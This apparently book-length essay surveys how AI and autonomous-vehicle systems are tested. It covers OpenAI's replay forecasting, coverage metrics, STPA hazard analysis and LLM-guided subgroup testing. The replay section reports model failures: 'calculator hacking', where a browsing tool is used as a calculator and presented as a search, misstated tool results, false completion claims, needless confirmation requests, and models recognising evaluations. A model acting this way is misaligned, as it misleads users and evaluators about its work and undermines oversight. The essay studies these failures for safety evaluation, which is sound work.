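With language models, a developer can compare a forecast directly with what happens after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model checks the replies for 20 kinds of failure, from abusive content to false claims of having finished a task. The share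 of replies with each failure is the forecast. After release, the same grading model checks a sample of real conversations with the new model.

The study covers about 1.3 million unaltered conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026, and the researchers do not pick out difficult ones. It leaves out business customers and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply to only part of OpenAI's traffic.

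OpenAI's usual safety test is closer to a stress test, because it consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared it with replay on nine kinds of prohibited content across three changes of model, for a total of 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real failure rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the usual test in 7 (54%). In three of the usual test's six misses, neither the old model nor the new one had produced any extremist content on the test, so it could not predict a change. Across all 27 cases, replay was correct in 20 and the usual test in 16.

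Replay can also estimate how often a failure will happen. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. As with image classifiers, this correlation needs a baseline for comparison, because some failures are much more common than others whichever model is running. Williams and colleagues used the simplest baseline available, which assumes that each failure will be as common with the new model as with the last.

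For GPT-5.4, replay was closer than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts are most useful in such cases, though nobody knows before release which rates will change. The results for individual failures varied widely.

| Failure, per 100,000 replies | Rate with previous model | Replay forecast | Actual rate |
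|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts. But replay predicted that calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web-browsing tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search, would become less common, and it became more common, at 21 times the forecast rate. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model and conversations matched, any error had to come from the test setup. The setup caused most of the largest errors. Without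 that problem, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release, then revised them afterwards, before looking at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two mistakes that had made replay look better. Replay still beat rate estimates based on the difficult prompts (*p* = 0.047), but they say this result no longer counts as confirming their original hypothesis. The forecasts and outcomes also rely on the same grader, so both miss any failure it can't recognise.

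Replay's advantage may come partly from not looking like a test. When Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its behaviour and asked whether each came from an evaluation, it classified at least 98.9% of records from conventional tests as evaluations. It classified 5.4% of real conversations the same way, and OpenAI reports 5.1% for replayed ones. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test can pass without showing how it will behave with users.

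Replay is harder for agents, which use tools to edit files or send requests. An unreleased agent could do real damage on live systems, so another language model has to simulate the tools' responses. When the simulator had only basic information, a second model acting as judge could easily tell the simulated sessions from real ones. When the simulator also had the original session, a copy of the code and examples of past tool responses, the judge picked the real session about half the time, no better than guessing. This shows that the simulated sessions look realistic to a model, which is weaker evidence than a correct forecast of failures after release.

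### Familiar failures and new ones

Forecasting 20 known failures does not show whether replay can find one that nobody has listed. To look for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI has an automated auditor read the replies. The evidence that this works is a single case, calculator hacking, which was new in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that an audit of replayed conversations would have exposed it before the release, but they already knew that the failure existed when they ran the check, and it was fairly common.

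The case shows that old conversations can reveal a new failure. Users had also asked the older model for calculations, and the new behaviour came from the new model. Like a surprising error on an ordinary street photograph, the failure occurred on a familiar kind of input. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations after GPT-5.4's release found no new kind of failure, so that model offered no further chance to check whether old conversations can reveal one. The researchers calculated that they would probably have caught any failure that occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, assuming the auditor notices every failure that appears at least ten times.

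Replaying past conversations can miss rare failures if the sample is too small. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure failures that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and it describes replay as an addition to adversarial testing, not a replacement. Someone who searches for a rare and dangerous failure may find it in an afternoon, but will learn little about how often users will encounter it.

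Replaying more conversations does not help when the conversations are out of date. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent OpenAI data to 2.44, and the forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. Forecasts from public data are still useful to an outside auditor without access to private data, at least for ordinary chat. They are less useful for a new ability or tool, because conversations recorded before its release can't show what people will ask it to do.

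## What coverage percentages count

The denominator of a coverage percentage is the number of items on a list of things the tests could exercise. Someone chooses that list, and adding items to it can lower the percentage even if the tests stay the same, as when the tester added a traffic officer to a list of fog, blur and noise. In practice, most lists consist of parts of a program, neurons in a network, combinations of factors, or situations in the operational design domain.

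### Program code

Statement coverage is the share of a program's instructions that ran at least once during testing. Branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes at the program's decision points that occurred during testing. Both reveal code that no test has run, where a fault could go unnoticed.

Aviation authorities expect more of software whose failure could bring down an aircraft. The standard they accept, DO-178C, requires *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) for such software. A decision is a yes-or-no result in the code, such as whether to brake, and a condition is one of the yes-or-no facts it depends on. Testers have to show that changing each condition alone can change the decision.

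Suppose a car should brake if there is a pedestrian ahead or a red light, and the car is moving. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Pedestrian ahead | Red light | Car moving | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Brake |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | Don't brake |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Brake |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Don't brake |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the pedestrian condition, and they lead to different decisions. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for the light, and tests 1 and 4 for the car's movement. MC/DC therefore needs only four of the eight possible combinations of these three conditions. With ten conditions, it can need as few as 11 of the 1,024 combinations.

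MC/DC is good at finding faulty logic, such as an "and" where the programmer should have written "or". It cannot find a condition that the programmer left out. If the rule leaves out traffic officers, no line of code deals with them, and the four tests still score 100%. MC/DC can also miss a wrong number. If the program treats a car as moving only above 5 km/h, tests at 0 and 30 km/h will not reveal the mistake. Aviation engineers reduce the risk of omissions by writing tests from the software's requirements and then using coverage to see which code those tests missed, but this doesn't help if nobody wrote the requirement.

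Even for the same program, tests can cover 100% of one list but not of another. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, note that exercising every condition does not guarantee exercising every branch. For example, a car might follow the rule "brake if there is a pedestrian or a red light". If one test has only a pedestrian and another has only a red light, each condition is true in one test and false in the other. But the car brakes in both, so the "don't brake" branch is never tested.

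Code coverage is of little use for a neural network because whatever the network has learned, about pedestrians for example, is stored in numbers rather than in the code. The program mostly multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, and a single photograph may run nearly every line.

### Neuron activations

Researchers therefore looked for something inside the network to count. A neuron is one of the small units whose outputs a network combines. In 2017 the developers of the testing tool DeepXplore proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test input. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) compares this with testing code, where running more of a program's statements gives a better chance of finding a fault. By this analogy, activating more neurons should do the same for a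 network.

The same test images can produce different coverage percentages, depending on the threshold and on what is counted. Suppose a test suite pushes 900 of a network's 1,000 neurons above the threshold, for a coverage of 90%. A higher threshold would lower that figure. A stricter measure, k-multisection neuron coverage, divides each neuron's output range into *k* sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. With ten sections per neuron, there are 10,000 sections in total, and if the same images reach 4,000 of them, coverage is 40%.

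Coverage measures show which parts of a network the tests have barely used, and a program can then search for inputs that activate those parts. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 89 papers on this approach in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*. They call the idea that more coverage makes finding errors more likely an "underlying assumption" of the field, and they list the link between coverage and the aims of testing among its open problems.

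The evidence for that link is weak. Kim and colleagues' review describes an experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues in which raising neuron coverage could produce less natural inputs and even coincide with worse fault detection. Other studies in the review found that higher coverage did not always accompany better models, and that coverage was often less effective than adversarial methods.

Kim and colleagues focus on Neural Coverage (NLC), a newer measure that Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023. It needs no threshold because it measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. But adding tests can lower the score. If two images give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

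To fix this, Yuan and colleagues update the score only when it rises, which makes it depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score stays at 100, but if +5 and −5 come first, it ends at 62.5. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same ImageNet images 20 times, the lowest score for one network was 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so nobody can convert it into a percentage or use it to decide when to stop testing.

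Yuan and colleagues judged coverage measures partly by whether ordinary test images scored higher than images with small adversarial changes that left the network's answers the same. They assumed that the altered images made a weaker test. Kim and colleagues checked this with 101 versions of a network that contained planted faults imitating common mistakes by developers. The ordinary images exposed 44 of the faulty versions and the altered images exposed 46. This result undermines the assumption that the altered images are worse, though a difference of two does not prove that they are better.

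Yuan and colleagues had also assumed that 10,000 different photographs are more diverse than noisy copies of 100 photographs. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues sorted a test set into 100 clusters by how the images activated the network, took one image from each, and filled a new test set with noisy copies of those 100 images. The pattern of activations stayed close to that of the full set. When all 100 images came from a single cluster, the difference from the full set was more than 140 times as large.

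An activation-based measure can therefore give noisy copies of a few well-chosen photographs about the same coverage as thousands of separate photographs, even though the copies show only what was in the originals. Conversely, if a network has never learned to tell traffic officers from pedestrians, the first photograph of an officer may activate no new neurons and add nothing to coverage.

Kim and colleagues think neuron coverage may still help to steer programs that generate tests, and they recommend judging each coverage measure by how well it responds to many kinds of fault. Most studies have used only adversarial examples, and the field still lacks a comprehensive collection of real faults. Until that changes, 100% neuron coverage describes the network's activity but has no known relation to its failure rate.

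### Combinations of factors

Testers can also ignore the system's internal workings and list the conditions it will operate in. If they choose ten factors, such as weather, time of day and type of road, and give each one four values, there are 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, full combinations, which is too many to stage or film.

*Combinatorial testing* shortens the list by counting only small groups of values. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 value pairs, such as "fog at night". The same ten factors form 120 groups of three, with 64 combinations each, which makes 7,680 value triples.

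Each test sets all ten factors, so it covers 45 value pairs. Covering all 720 pairs therefore takes at least 720 ÷ 45 = 16 tests, but 16 are not enough for ten factors. Sixteen tests would have to cover every pair exactly once, so no two tests could share values on more than one factor. But each value of a factor would appear in exactly four tests, so any given test would match three others on each of the ten factors. That makes 30 matches among only 15 other tests, so some of those tests would have to match it on more than one factor.

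Twenty-eight tests can cover every pair of values among ten factors with four values each. Sixteen tests can cover all pairs among the first five factors. If the other five factors copy the values of the first five, those tests also cover every other pair except, for each factor and its copy, the 12 pairs in which their values differ. Twelve more tests cover these, each giving one value to all of the first five factors and a different value to all of their copies.

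The same 28 tests then have very different coverage depending on the list:

| What the tester lists | Length of list | Covered by the 28 tests | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| Value pairs | 720 | 720 | 100% |
| Value triples | 7,680 | At most 3,360 | At most 44% |
| Full combinations | 1,048,576 | 28 | 0.003% |

If a system fails whenever two particular values occur together, one of the 28 tests is certain to trigger the failure. Choosing 28 tests at random would not guarantee this. The tests may miss a failure that requires more than two values, such as fog, darkness and a wet road together, or one that occurs only in part of a value's range, such as in very thick fog.

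Now suppose the tester left an eleventh factor off the list: what controls the junction. It could be traffic lights, signs, a police officer or nothing. Traffic lights control the junction in all 28 tests, so this factor never varies, but the tester still reports covering 720 out of 720 pairs, or 100%.

Adding the eleventh factor to the list raises the number of pairs to 880. The tests already cover 40 of the 160 new pairs, because each value of the other ten factors has appeared with traffic lights. Coverage falls to 760 out of 880, or 86%. That still looks high even though no test includes a police officer, so a tester should also report coverage for each factor separately. Calculations on the first ten factors could not have revealed the eleventh, so someone has to find it by other means, such as analysing hazards.

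### Situations in the operational design domain

Developers of driverless vehicles often measure coverage by dividing the operational design domain into types of situation and counting how many types appear in their tests or recordings. A score of 100% means that every type on the list has appeared at least once, or as often as the developers require. The score does not measure how well the system handled those situations, and situations of the same type can still differ.

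Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, estimate that a person needs 10 to 15 minutes to label each short recorded scene, or at least 15,000 hours for their 90,000 scenes. They took their labels from SHRP2, an American study of ordinary drivers, whose list of conflicts includes rear-end near-collisions and cars turning across another's path. They trained a vision-language model on 8,000 labelled scenes, tested it on another 2,000, and used it to label the remaining 80,000. They then trained a much smaller model, also called SCOUT, to predict the labels from data that the car's own perception software had already computed. The smaller model takes 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 for the larger one.

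SCOUT's average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.80, and the larger model's was 0.84. The reference labels came mostly from an automated program, so the scores measure agreement with that program. On average, about 18% of SCOUT's positive labels were wrong. Mistakes matter most for rare conflicts, where one false label can make an empty category look covered.

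The length of the list is uncertain. Yildiz and colleagues say the full list has 95 types of conflict, of which they used 68, but the counts in their table add up to 96 and 75. A more serious limitation is that the categories describe how vehicles approach one another. Waymo's crash after a traffic officer disappeared from view would probably count as two vehicles on intersecting paths, like any other collision at a crossroads, so a fleet could record every type of conflict on the list without encountering a traffic officer.

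### Weighting situations by frequency or risk

A plain count treats a daily event and a once-a-year event as equal, which is one of Wiesbrock's objections in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026). His example is a classifier that is right for 85% of dogs and 95% of cats. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. With Germany's ratio of about three dogs to four cats, it is 90.7%. Combinatorial test suites have the same problem, because they give rare and common combinations similar numbers of tests.

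Wiesbrock proposes giving every type of situation a probability. Testers first describe the operational design domain as a structured set of objects, properties and relations. His example is driverless trains, with their tracks, signals and weather. Testers then estimate how often each property occurs and how some properties depend on others, and a program calculates the probabilities of the combinations. Test cases drawn at random from this model should reflect real use, so testers can use ordinary statistics to calculate how many they need for a given accuracy target.

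The calculation assumes that the description is complete. A situation the testers left out has no probability in the model, so they would need a separate estimate of how often such situations occur. Wiesbrock also wants each type to be narrow enough that the system fails at about the same rate throughout, but he concedes that testers can hardly achieve this systematically.

Weighting by frequency can also make edge cases less visible. If a model has 100 types of situation and the tests miss one that accounts for 0.05% of journeys, coverage is 99% by count but 99.95% by probability. Weighting is appropriate for estimating an overall failure rate, but not for finding a rare failure that could kill someone.

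*Targeting the Right Situations* (Proma, 2026) weights situations by risk instead. Proma's system tests simulated drones that fly through underground mines. It scores the risk of each situation using rules based on expert knowledge, and runs only those that score above 0.7. Dark, narrow tunnels score higher than wide, well-lit ones. Proma planted faults in five copies of the flight software and tested each copy ten times. The high-risk situations exposed a fault in 48 of the 50 runs (96%), compared with 12 (24%) for random situations.

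The percentages here also depend on the denominator. The high-risk tests exposed all five faults at least once and the random tests exposed four, so by number of faults the comparison is 100% to 80%. The high-risk tests exposed faults much more reliably, and they caught a combined fault that all ten random runs missed. But there were only five faults, and they happened to appear in situations the experts considered risky. The method never runs low-risk situations, so it would miss a fault that appears only in good light, such as one caused by glare from a lamp.

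### How RISC found more failures

RISC (Risk-Informed Slice Coverage) applies the same idea to recorded data. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, tried it on a program that detects pedestrians in photographs. He asked a language model for dangerous conditions, or "risk slices", and kept six after reviewing its suggestions: night, pedestrians partly hidden by vehicles, small or distant pedestrians, motion blur, glare, and crowds. He dropped a seventh, people at crosswalks, because the available software could not identify it reliably, so the list depends partly on what was easy to measure.

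Each slice gets a weight in proportion to:

severity × exposure × (1 / detectability) × overreliance

Exposure is how plausible the condition is in use, detectability is how easily the system copes with it, and overreliance is the danger that good average results lead people to trust the system too much. A frame's risk score is the sum of the weights of the slices it belongs to. Hidden pedestrians have the highest weight (0.23) and blur the lowest (0.05).

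Hüger took 1,000 frames from the public Zenseact Open Dataset and compared three ways of choosing 200 of them to examine. The share of chosen frames that counted as critical failures was 34.0% (68 frames) with random selection, 35.0% with simple hand-written rules, and 98.5% (197 frames) with selection by highest risk score.

Much of this rise follows from the definition of a critical failure. A frame counts only if the detector missed at least one pedestrian and the frame belongs to a risk slice. Since 634 of the 1,000 frames belonged to no slice, random selection would score at most about 37% on average, even with a detector that failed on every frame. Random selection came close to that limit because the detector, a very small model, missed more than 95% of the pedestrians. Choosing 200 frames at random from the 366 in a slice would probably have scored about 93%. Most of the gain therefore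 came from leaving out frames that could not count, and the weights added little.

The detector missed 87.3% of pedestrians in the selected frames and 95.5% in the random frames, so the selected frames were not harder by every measure. One reason is that Hüger used a detector's own output to identify small pedestrians, hidden pedestrians and crowds. If that detector detects nobody in a frame, the frame can't enter any of those three slices, however many people are in it. Hüger acknowledges this overlap between choosing frames and testing the detector. He also warns that the 98.5% measures how productive the search was, not how robust the detector is.

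RISC can only select from frames already recorded. The collection of 1,000 contained two night frames and three with glare. RISC selected both night frames, which is still too few to draw any conclusion about darkness. It selected none with glare, because 249 frames showed a small or distant pedestrian, and each of those outscored a frame with glare alone. Hüger says to report the results anyway and state which slices have too little evidence. A reader then learns that the test provided almost no evidence about night driving, which isn't apparent from the 34.0% or 98.5% figures. But the warning can only cover conditions on the list, which does not include traffic officers.

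### What AI safety benchmarks cover

General-purpose AI systems have no agreed list of situations to use as the denominator for a coverage percentage. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) instead examined what kinds of risk existing tests address. They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for comparing AI models, and sorted them by whether people are aware of the risk each one addresses and whether they understand it.

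| Category | What the benchmarks address | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Documented failures, such as toxic language or familiar ways of evading a model's safeguards | 170 | 81% |
| Known unknowns | Expected kinds of failure whose exact form is uncertain | 33 | 16% |
| Unknown knowns | Problems documented in other research but neglected in safety tests | 5 | 2% |
| Unknown unknowns | Wholly unforeseen behaviour | 2 | 1% |

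The category depends on the method as well as the subject. A benchmark that repeats a fixed set of prompts known to defeat safeguards counts as a known known, while GPTFuzz, which automatically searches for new ones, counts as a known unknown.

The two benchmarks in the last category can more easily reveal unexpected behaviour. In one, Perez and colleagues used language models to write the tests and found that some behaviours get worse as models get larger. The other, LLMArena, lets several models interact, which can produce behaviour such as herding that a test of a single model would not show. Once researchers have described such a behaviour, a new benchmark for it would be a known known. The last category will therefore always be small, and its low number is partly due to how Yu and colleagues defined it.

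The sorting also required judgement. Two researchers first classified ten benchmarks independently and compared their answers. The team then divided up the full set, with a second person checking each decision, and settled disagreements by discussion. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative rather than precise. They searched for benchmarks by keyword and stopped when new ones no longer revealed new patterns, so 2 out of 210 is not an estimate for all safety tests. But moving a few benchmarks between categories would not change the main result, because known knowns outnumber everything else by more than four to one.

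Other figures in the review point to gaps similar to those in driving. Yu and colleagues found that 186 of the 210 benchmarks use fixed data prepared in advance. They also found that 143 test only single exchanges with a model, which excludes any failure that develops over a conversation. They recommend that every benchmark state which risks it leaves out, but found that only 72 do so explicitly.

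## Deriving test scenarios from hazards and expert knowledge

A tester can also start with an outcome that must not happen, such as a car driving into crossing traffic. The tester works out what could cause it, and only then looks for data or builds a scene to test it. This method can produce a scenario with a traffic officer even if no photograph shows one, provided that somebody involved knows what traffic officers do.

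### From losses to causes

Older ways of analysing hazards mostly look for parts that break. Fault tree analysis, for example, starts from an accident and traces it back through combinations of failures. Leveson and Thomas argue in *STPA Handbook* (2018) that complex systems can also cause accidents when every part works as intended. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The legs gave a false signal when they unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had included it in the software requirements, and the engines shut down 40 metres above the surface.

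Their alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts list the losses and hazards, draw a diagram of who or what controls the system, identify commands that could be unsafe, and look for what might cause those commands. One example is a driverless car that loses sight of an officer who has told it to wait.

A *loss* is anything the people concerned are not willing to accept. For the car, the list could be:

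- L-1: death or injury
- L-2: damage to vehicles
- L-3: delay to ambulances and other traffic

A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. It has to be something the designers can influence. They can't decide whether a van will cross the junction, but they can influence whether their car is in its way. Two hazards are enough here:

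- H-1: the car enters a junction while other traffic has priority (L-1, L-2)
- H-2: the car blocks a junction that it should have cleared (L-3)

Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage, because gaps are harder to spot in a long list. Neither of the hazards above involves an officer, and each also gives a safety constraint when reversed. For example, H-1 becomes the constraint that the car must not enter a junction while other traffic has priority.

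The *control structure* is a diagram with the highest authority at the top. Here the officer is above the driving software, which is above the brakes, motor and steering. Commands go down and feedback goes up. Each controller has a process model (its current picture of the situation) and a rule for choosing commands. The software's process model should include whether an order to wait is in force.

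Drawing the diagram can reveal a flaw before the analysis continues. In this diagram, the software's only feedback about the order is the camera's view of the officer, so it can't check the order directly when something blocks that view.

An *unsafe control action* is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types. If the command is "hold the car still", they could be:

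| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software does not hold the car when an officer signals it to wait | H-1 |
| Given | The software holds the car after an officer has waved it through | H-2 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The software starts to hold the car only after it has entered the junction | H-1, H-2 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The software stops holding the car before the officer releases it | H-1 |

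The context has to describe the real situation, not the software's interpretation of it. "Before the officer releases it" is a correct context, but "when the software wrongly concludes that the officer has left" is a cause and belongs in the next step.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". This is plausible, since a command can only be missing, wrong for the situation, badly timed or of the wrong duration. But the proof does not cover the contexts. Analysts who leave the officer out of the diagram can work through all four types for every other command and still miss the problem.

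*Causal scenarios* explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might not take effect. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, traces the lander's crash in this way. Vibration in the legs produced a touchdown signal, the software concluded that the spacecraft had landed, and it switched off the thrusters. For the last row of the table, analysts could write:

1. A van hides the officer. The software treats "no officer in view" as "no order in force" and lets the car go.
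2. The software keeps a record of the order but gives it too little weight once the junction looks clear.
3. The officer waves on the next lane, and the software applies the signal to its own car.
4. The software keeps the brakes on, but they lose pressure and the car rolls down a slope.

The first two scenarios need a van that hides the officer for varying lengths of time, the third needs two lanes of waiting traffic, and the fourth needs a hill but no officer. The safety constraint is the test oracle for all four, so the car fails if it enters the junction while other traffic has priority, whatever the traffic lights show.

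### What hindsight adds

This example closely follows the crash behind Waymo's hand-signal recall, so the important choices were easy. The diagram includes a police officer but no school crossing guard, road worker with a stop sign or remote operator. The table analyses only the "hold" command, and the hidden officer is the first causal scenario on the list.

Analysts who had never heard of the crash would have many more scenarios to consider. If there were 20 commands, four types of unsafe action for each command, five contexts for each type and five possible causes for each context, they would have 2,000 to examine. The hidden officer might be among them, but nothing would mark it as important. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) similarly criticize STPA because it can produce many scenarios, of which only a few are edge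 cases.

Still, the analysis does not depend entirely on hindsight. Analysts have to ask who has authority over the car and what happens when feedback is missing, and they can ask both questions without knowing about any crash. A fair trial would have people apply the method without knowing how the accident happened. Leveson and Thomas report that such trials have been done, and that in some cases only STPA found the cause. Their handbook does not describe the trials or give the number of successes and failures.

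### Unknown hazards in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 is an international standard for road vehicles that covers the "safety of the intended functionality". It deals with cars that are dangerous because they can't cope with a situation, even though nothing has broken. According to Hodge and colleagues, it divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

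In their summary, clause 7 requires developers to look for *triggering conditions*, circumstances that expose a weakness in the system and lead to a hazardous event. Clause 8 requires them to reduce residual risk, the risk that remains after testing and correction, until any further reduction would cost far more than the added safety is worth. Clause 9 calls for a plan to find and correct problems, clause 10 covers tests of known scenarios, and clause 11 covers the search for unknown ones, for example through simulation and randomised scenarios.

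A van that hides a traffic officer belongs in area 3 if the developer has never considered it. Discovering the problem moves it to area 2, and a successful repair moves it to area 1. The standard therefore requires developers to present evidence that the residual risk is below an acceptable level, not to prove that area 3 is empty.

That evidence is hard to provide for area 3, because developers can count the scenarios they have moved out of it but not the ones still there. Randomised tests have the same limits as altered data, since they vary only what someone has listed.

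### Working back from insolvency

Banks use a similar method called a *reverse stress test*. In an ordinary stress test, a bank takes a shock, often one from the past, and calculates how much money it would lose. In a reverse stress test, the bank starts by assuming that it has failed and looks for events that could have caused the failure.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, recommended reverse stress tests in its 2009 *Principles for Sound Stress Testing Practices and Supervision*. It had found that historical scenarios gave too little warning of the financial crisis. Many banks had drawn their data from a long period of stability, so even their "severe" scenarios were mild. They had also relied on past relationships between markets, which broke down in the crisis, and they had little historical data on newer financial products.

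Suppose a bank has €60 billion in home loans, €10 billion in commercial property loans and €6 billion in capital to absorb losses. In the last recession, banks lost 1% on home loans and 8% on commercial property. A repeat would cost this bank €1.4 billion, and a recession twice as bad would cost €2.8 billion, so it passes both tests. For a reverse test, the bank looks for losses that would use up all its capital. If *h* and *c* are the percentage losses on the two kinds of loan, the bank's capital is gone when:

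0.6*h* + 0.1*c* = 6

Losses of 5% on home loans and 30% on commercial property would be enough, as would losses of 10% on home loans alone. The bank then has to identify what could cause such losses, such as the closure of a large employer in the region where most of its borrowers live, which would hurt both homeowners and shops.

The bank can calculate from its accounts exactly which combinations of losses would ruin it, whereas the car's developers have no equation that connects a collision to an officer's raised hand. But the bank can't tell from its accounts why borrowers would stop paying, so it still needs someone to think of the employer.

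### Using a language model to propose failures

Expert knowledge can also help testers decide where to look in data they already have. In *Context-Aware Testing*, Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2024) criticise programs that search a dataset for any subgroup in which a model does badly. Checking each subgroup is in effect a separate statistical test, and with enough tests some will give false alarms.

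For example, a table of patients might have ten columns with four possible values each. If a subgroup can specify values for any number of columns, there are 5<sup>10</sup> − 1, or 9,765,624, subgroups. Even if the model were equally accurate for everyone, testing each subgroup at the usual 5% significance threshold would flag up to about 490,000 of them by chance. The real number would be lower because many subgroups would contain no patients.

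Testers can demand stronger evidence, but then they miss real failures. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to about 0.000000005. Suppose the model is right for 90% of all patients but only 80% of a subgroup of 100. If the subgroup's true error rate were 10%, a result that bad would occur with a probability of about 0.002. That is far above the threshold, so the program would not flag this real weakness. If the tester had chosen ten subgroups in advance, the threshold would be 0.005 and the weakness would count as significant.

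Context-aware testing uses background knowledge to make that choice. Rauba and colleagues describe it as a function:

*π*(*c*, *D*, *m*) = {*S*<sub>1</sub>, …, *S<sub>m</sub>*}

Here *c* is the background knowledge, *D* is the dataset, and *S*<sub>1</sub> to *S<sub>m</sub>* are the *m* subgroups worth testing. The tester then checks whether the model's average error in each subgroup differs from its overall average error.

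Their program, SMART, uses a language model (GPT-4 in the main experiments) to propose the subgroups. Given a description of the data and, optionally, of the task, GPT-4 suggests where the model being tested might fail and why, and turns each suggestion into a condition such as "age 72 or over". SMART then tests the suggestion on the data. In one healthcare example, the data supported the suggestion that the model did worse for elderly patients, with an accuracy difference of 19.4 percentage points. The data did not support an equally reasonable suggestion about patients with several illnesses, where the difference was 2.7 points (*p* = 0.900).

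The check against data was essential. On a prostate cancer dataset, Rauba and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy between the worst subgroup each program found and the rest of the patients, using data withheld from the programs. For a logistic regression model, the gap was 37 percentage points for SMART and 26 for the best program that searched only the data. Without the check, GPT-4's suggestions produced a gap of 17 points, smaller than those found by four of the six data-only programs.

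In another experiment, the researchers simulated a dataset for predicting reoffending and made the model perform worse for one, two or three of five groups. They ran each version 20 times and recorded how many of the affected groups each program missed.

| Program | One group affected | Two groups | Three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0% | 5% | 38% |
| Divexplorer | 5% | 40% | 72% |
| Sliceline | 25% | 50% | 70% |
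| Pysubgroup | 65% | 75% | 68% |
| Autostrat | 75% | 88% | 92% |

This setup suited SMART because the simulated data described gender, race, age, income and education, which are among the first things a language model would suggest for reoffending. To see whether GPT-4's own biases affected the results, the researchers replaced some of the tested model's predictions for either a white or a black minority with random ones. When they replaced 1% of the group's predictions, SMART ranked the affected group as the worst in 78% of cases for both minorities. When they replaced 5%, it did so in 98% of cases.

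Rauba and colleagues also added meaningless columns to five real datasets. The data-only programs increasingly included these columns in the subgroups they flagged, but SMART consistently avoided them. Ignoring columns that sound irrelevant is usually sensible, but it can hide a real problem. Rauba and colleagues give patient ID as one example of a spurious subgroup, but if each hospital issues its own range of numbers, an ID could indicate which scanner was used. Mahmood and colleagues' pancreatic cancer program, described earlier, depended on that kind of clue.

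SMART works only on tables and needs meaningful column names. In 2024, 100 suggestions cost less than $0.50.

The more basic limit is that SMART needs data to test a suggestion. Suppose a tester has a table of driving scenes with columns for weather, time of day and type of road. GPT-4 could easily suggest that the car might fail when an officer directs traffic, but the table has no column for officers and no scene with one. Rauba and colleagues assume in a footnote that the necessary data are available, and say that if they are not, the suggestions could guide new data collection. The language model would then have helped to identify a gap in the data, but the tester still wouldn't know whether the car would fail.

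### Edge cases from AI agents

Simulation can remove this limit by creating the missing scene. Hodge and colleagues' framework, published in October 2026, uses two language models on a laptop to design difficult scenes for a simulated robot. The robot must visit numbered tiles around the edge of a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles.

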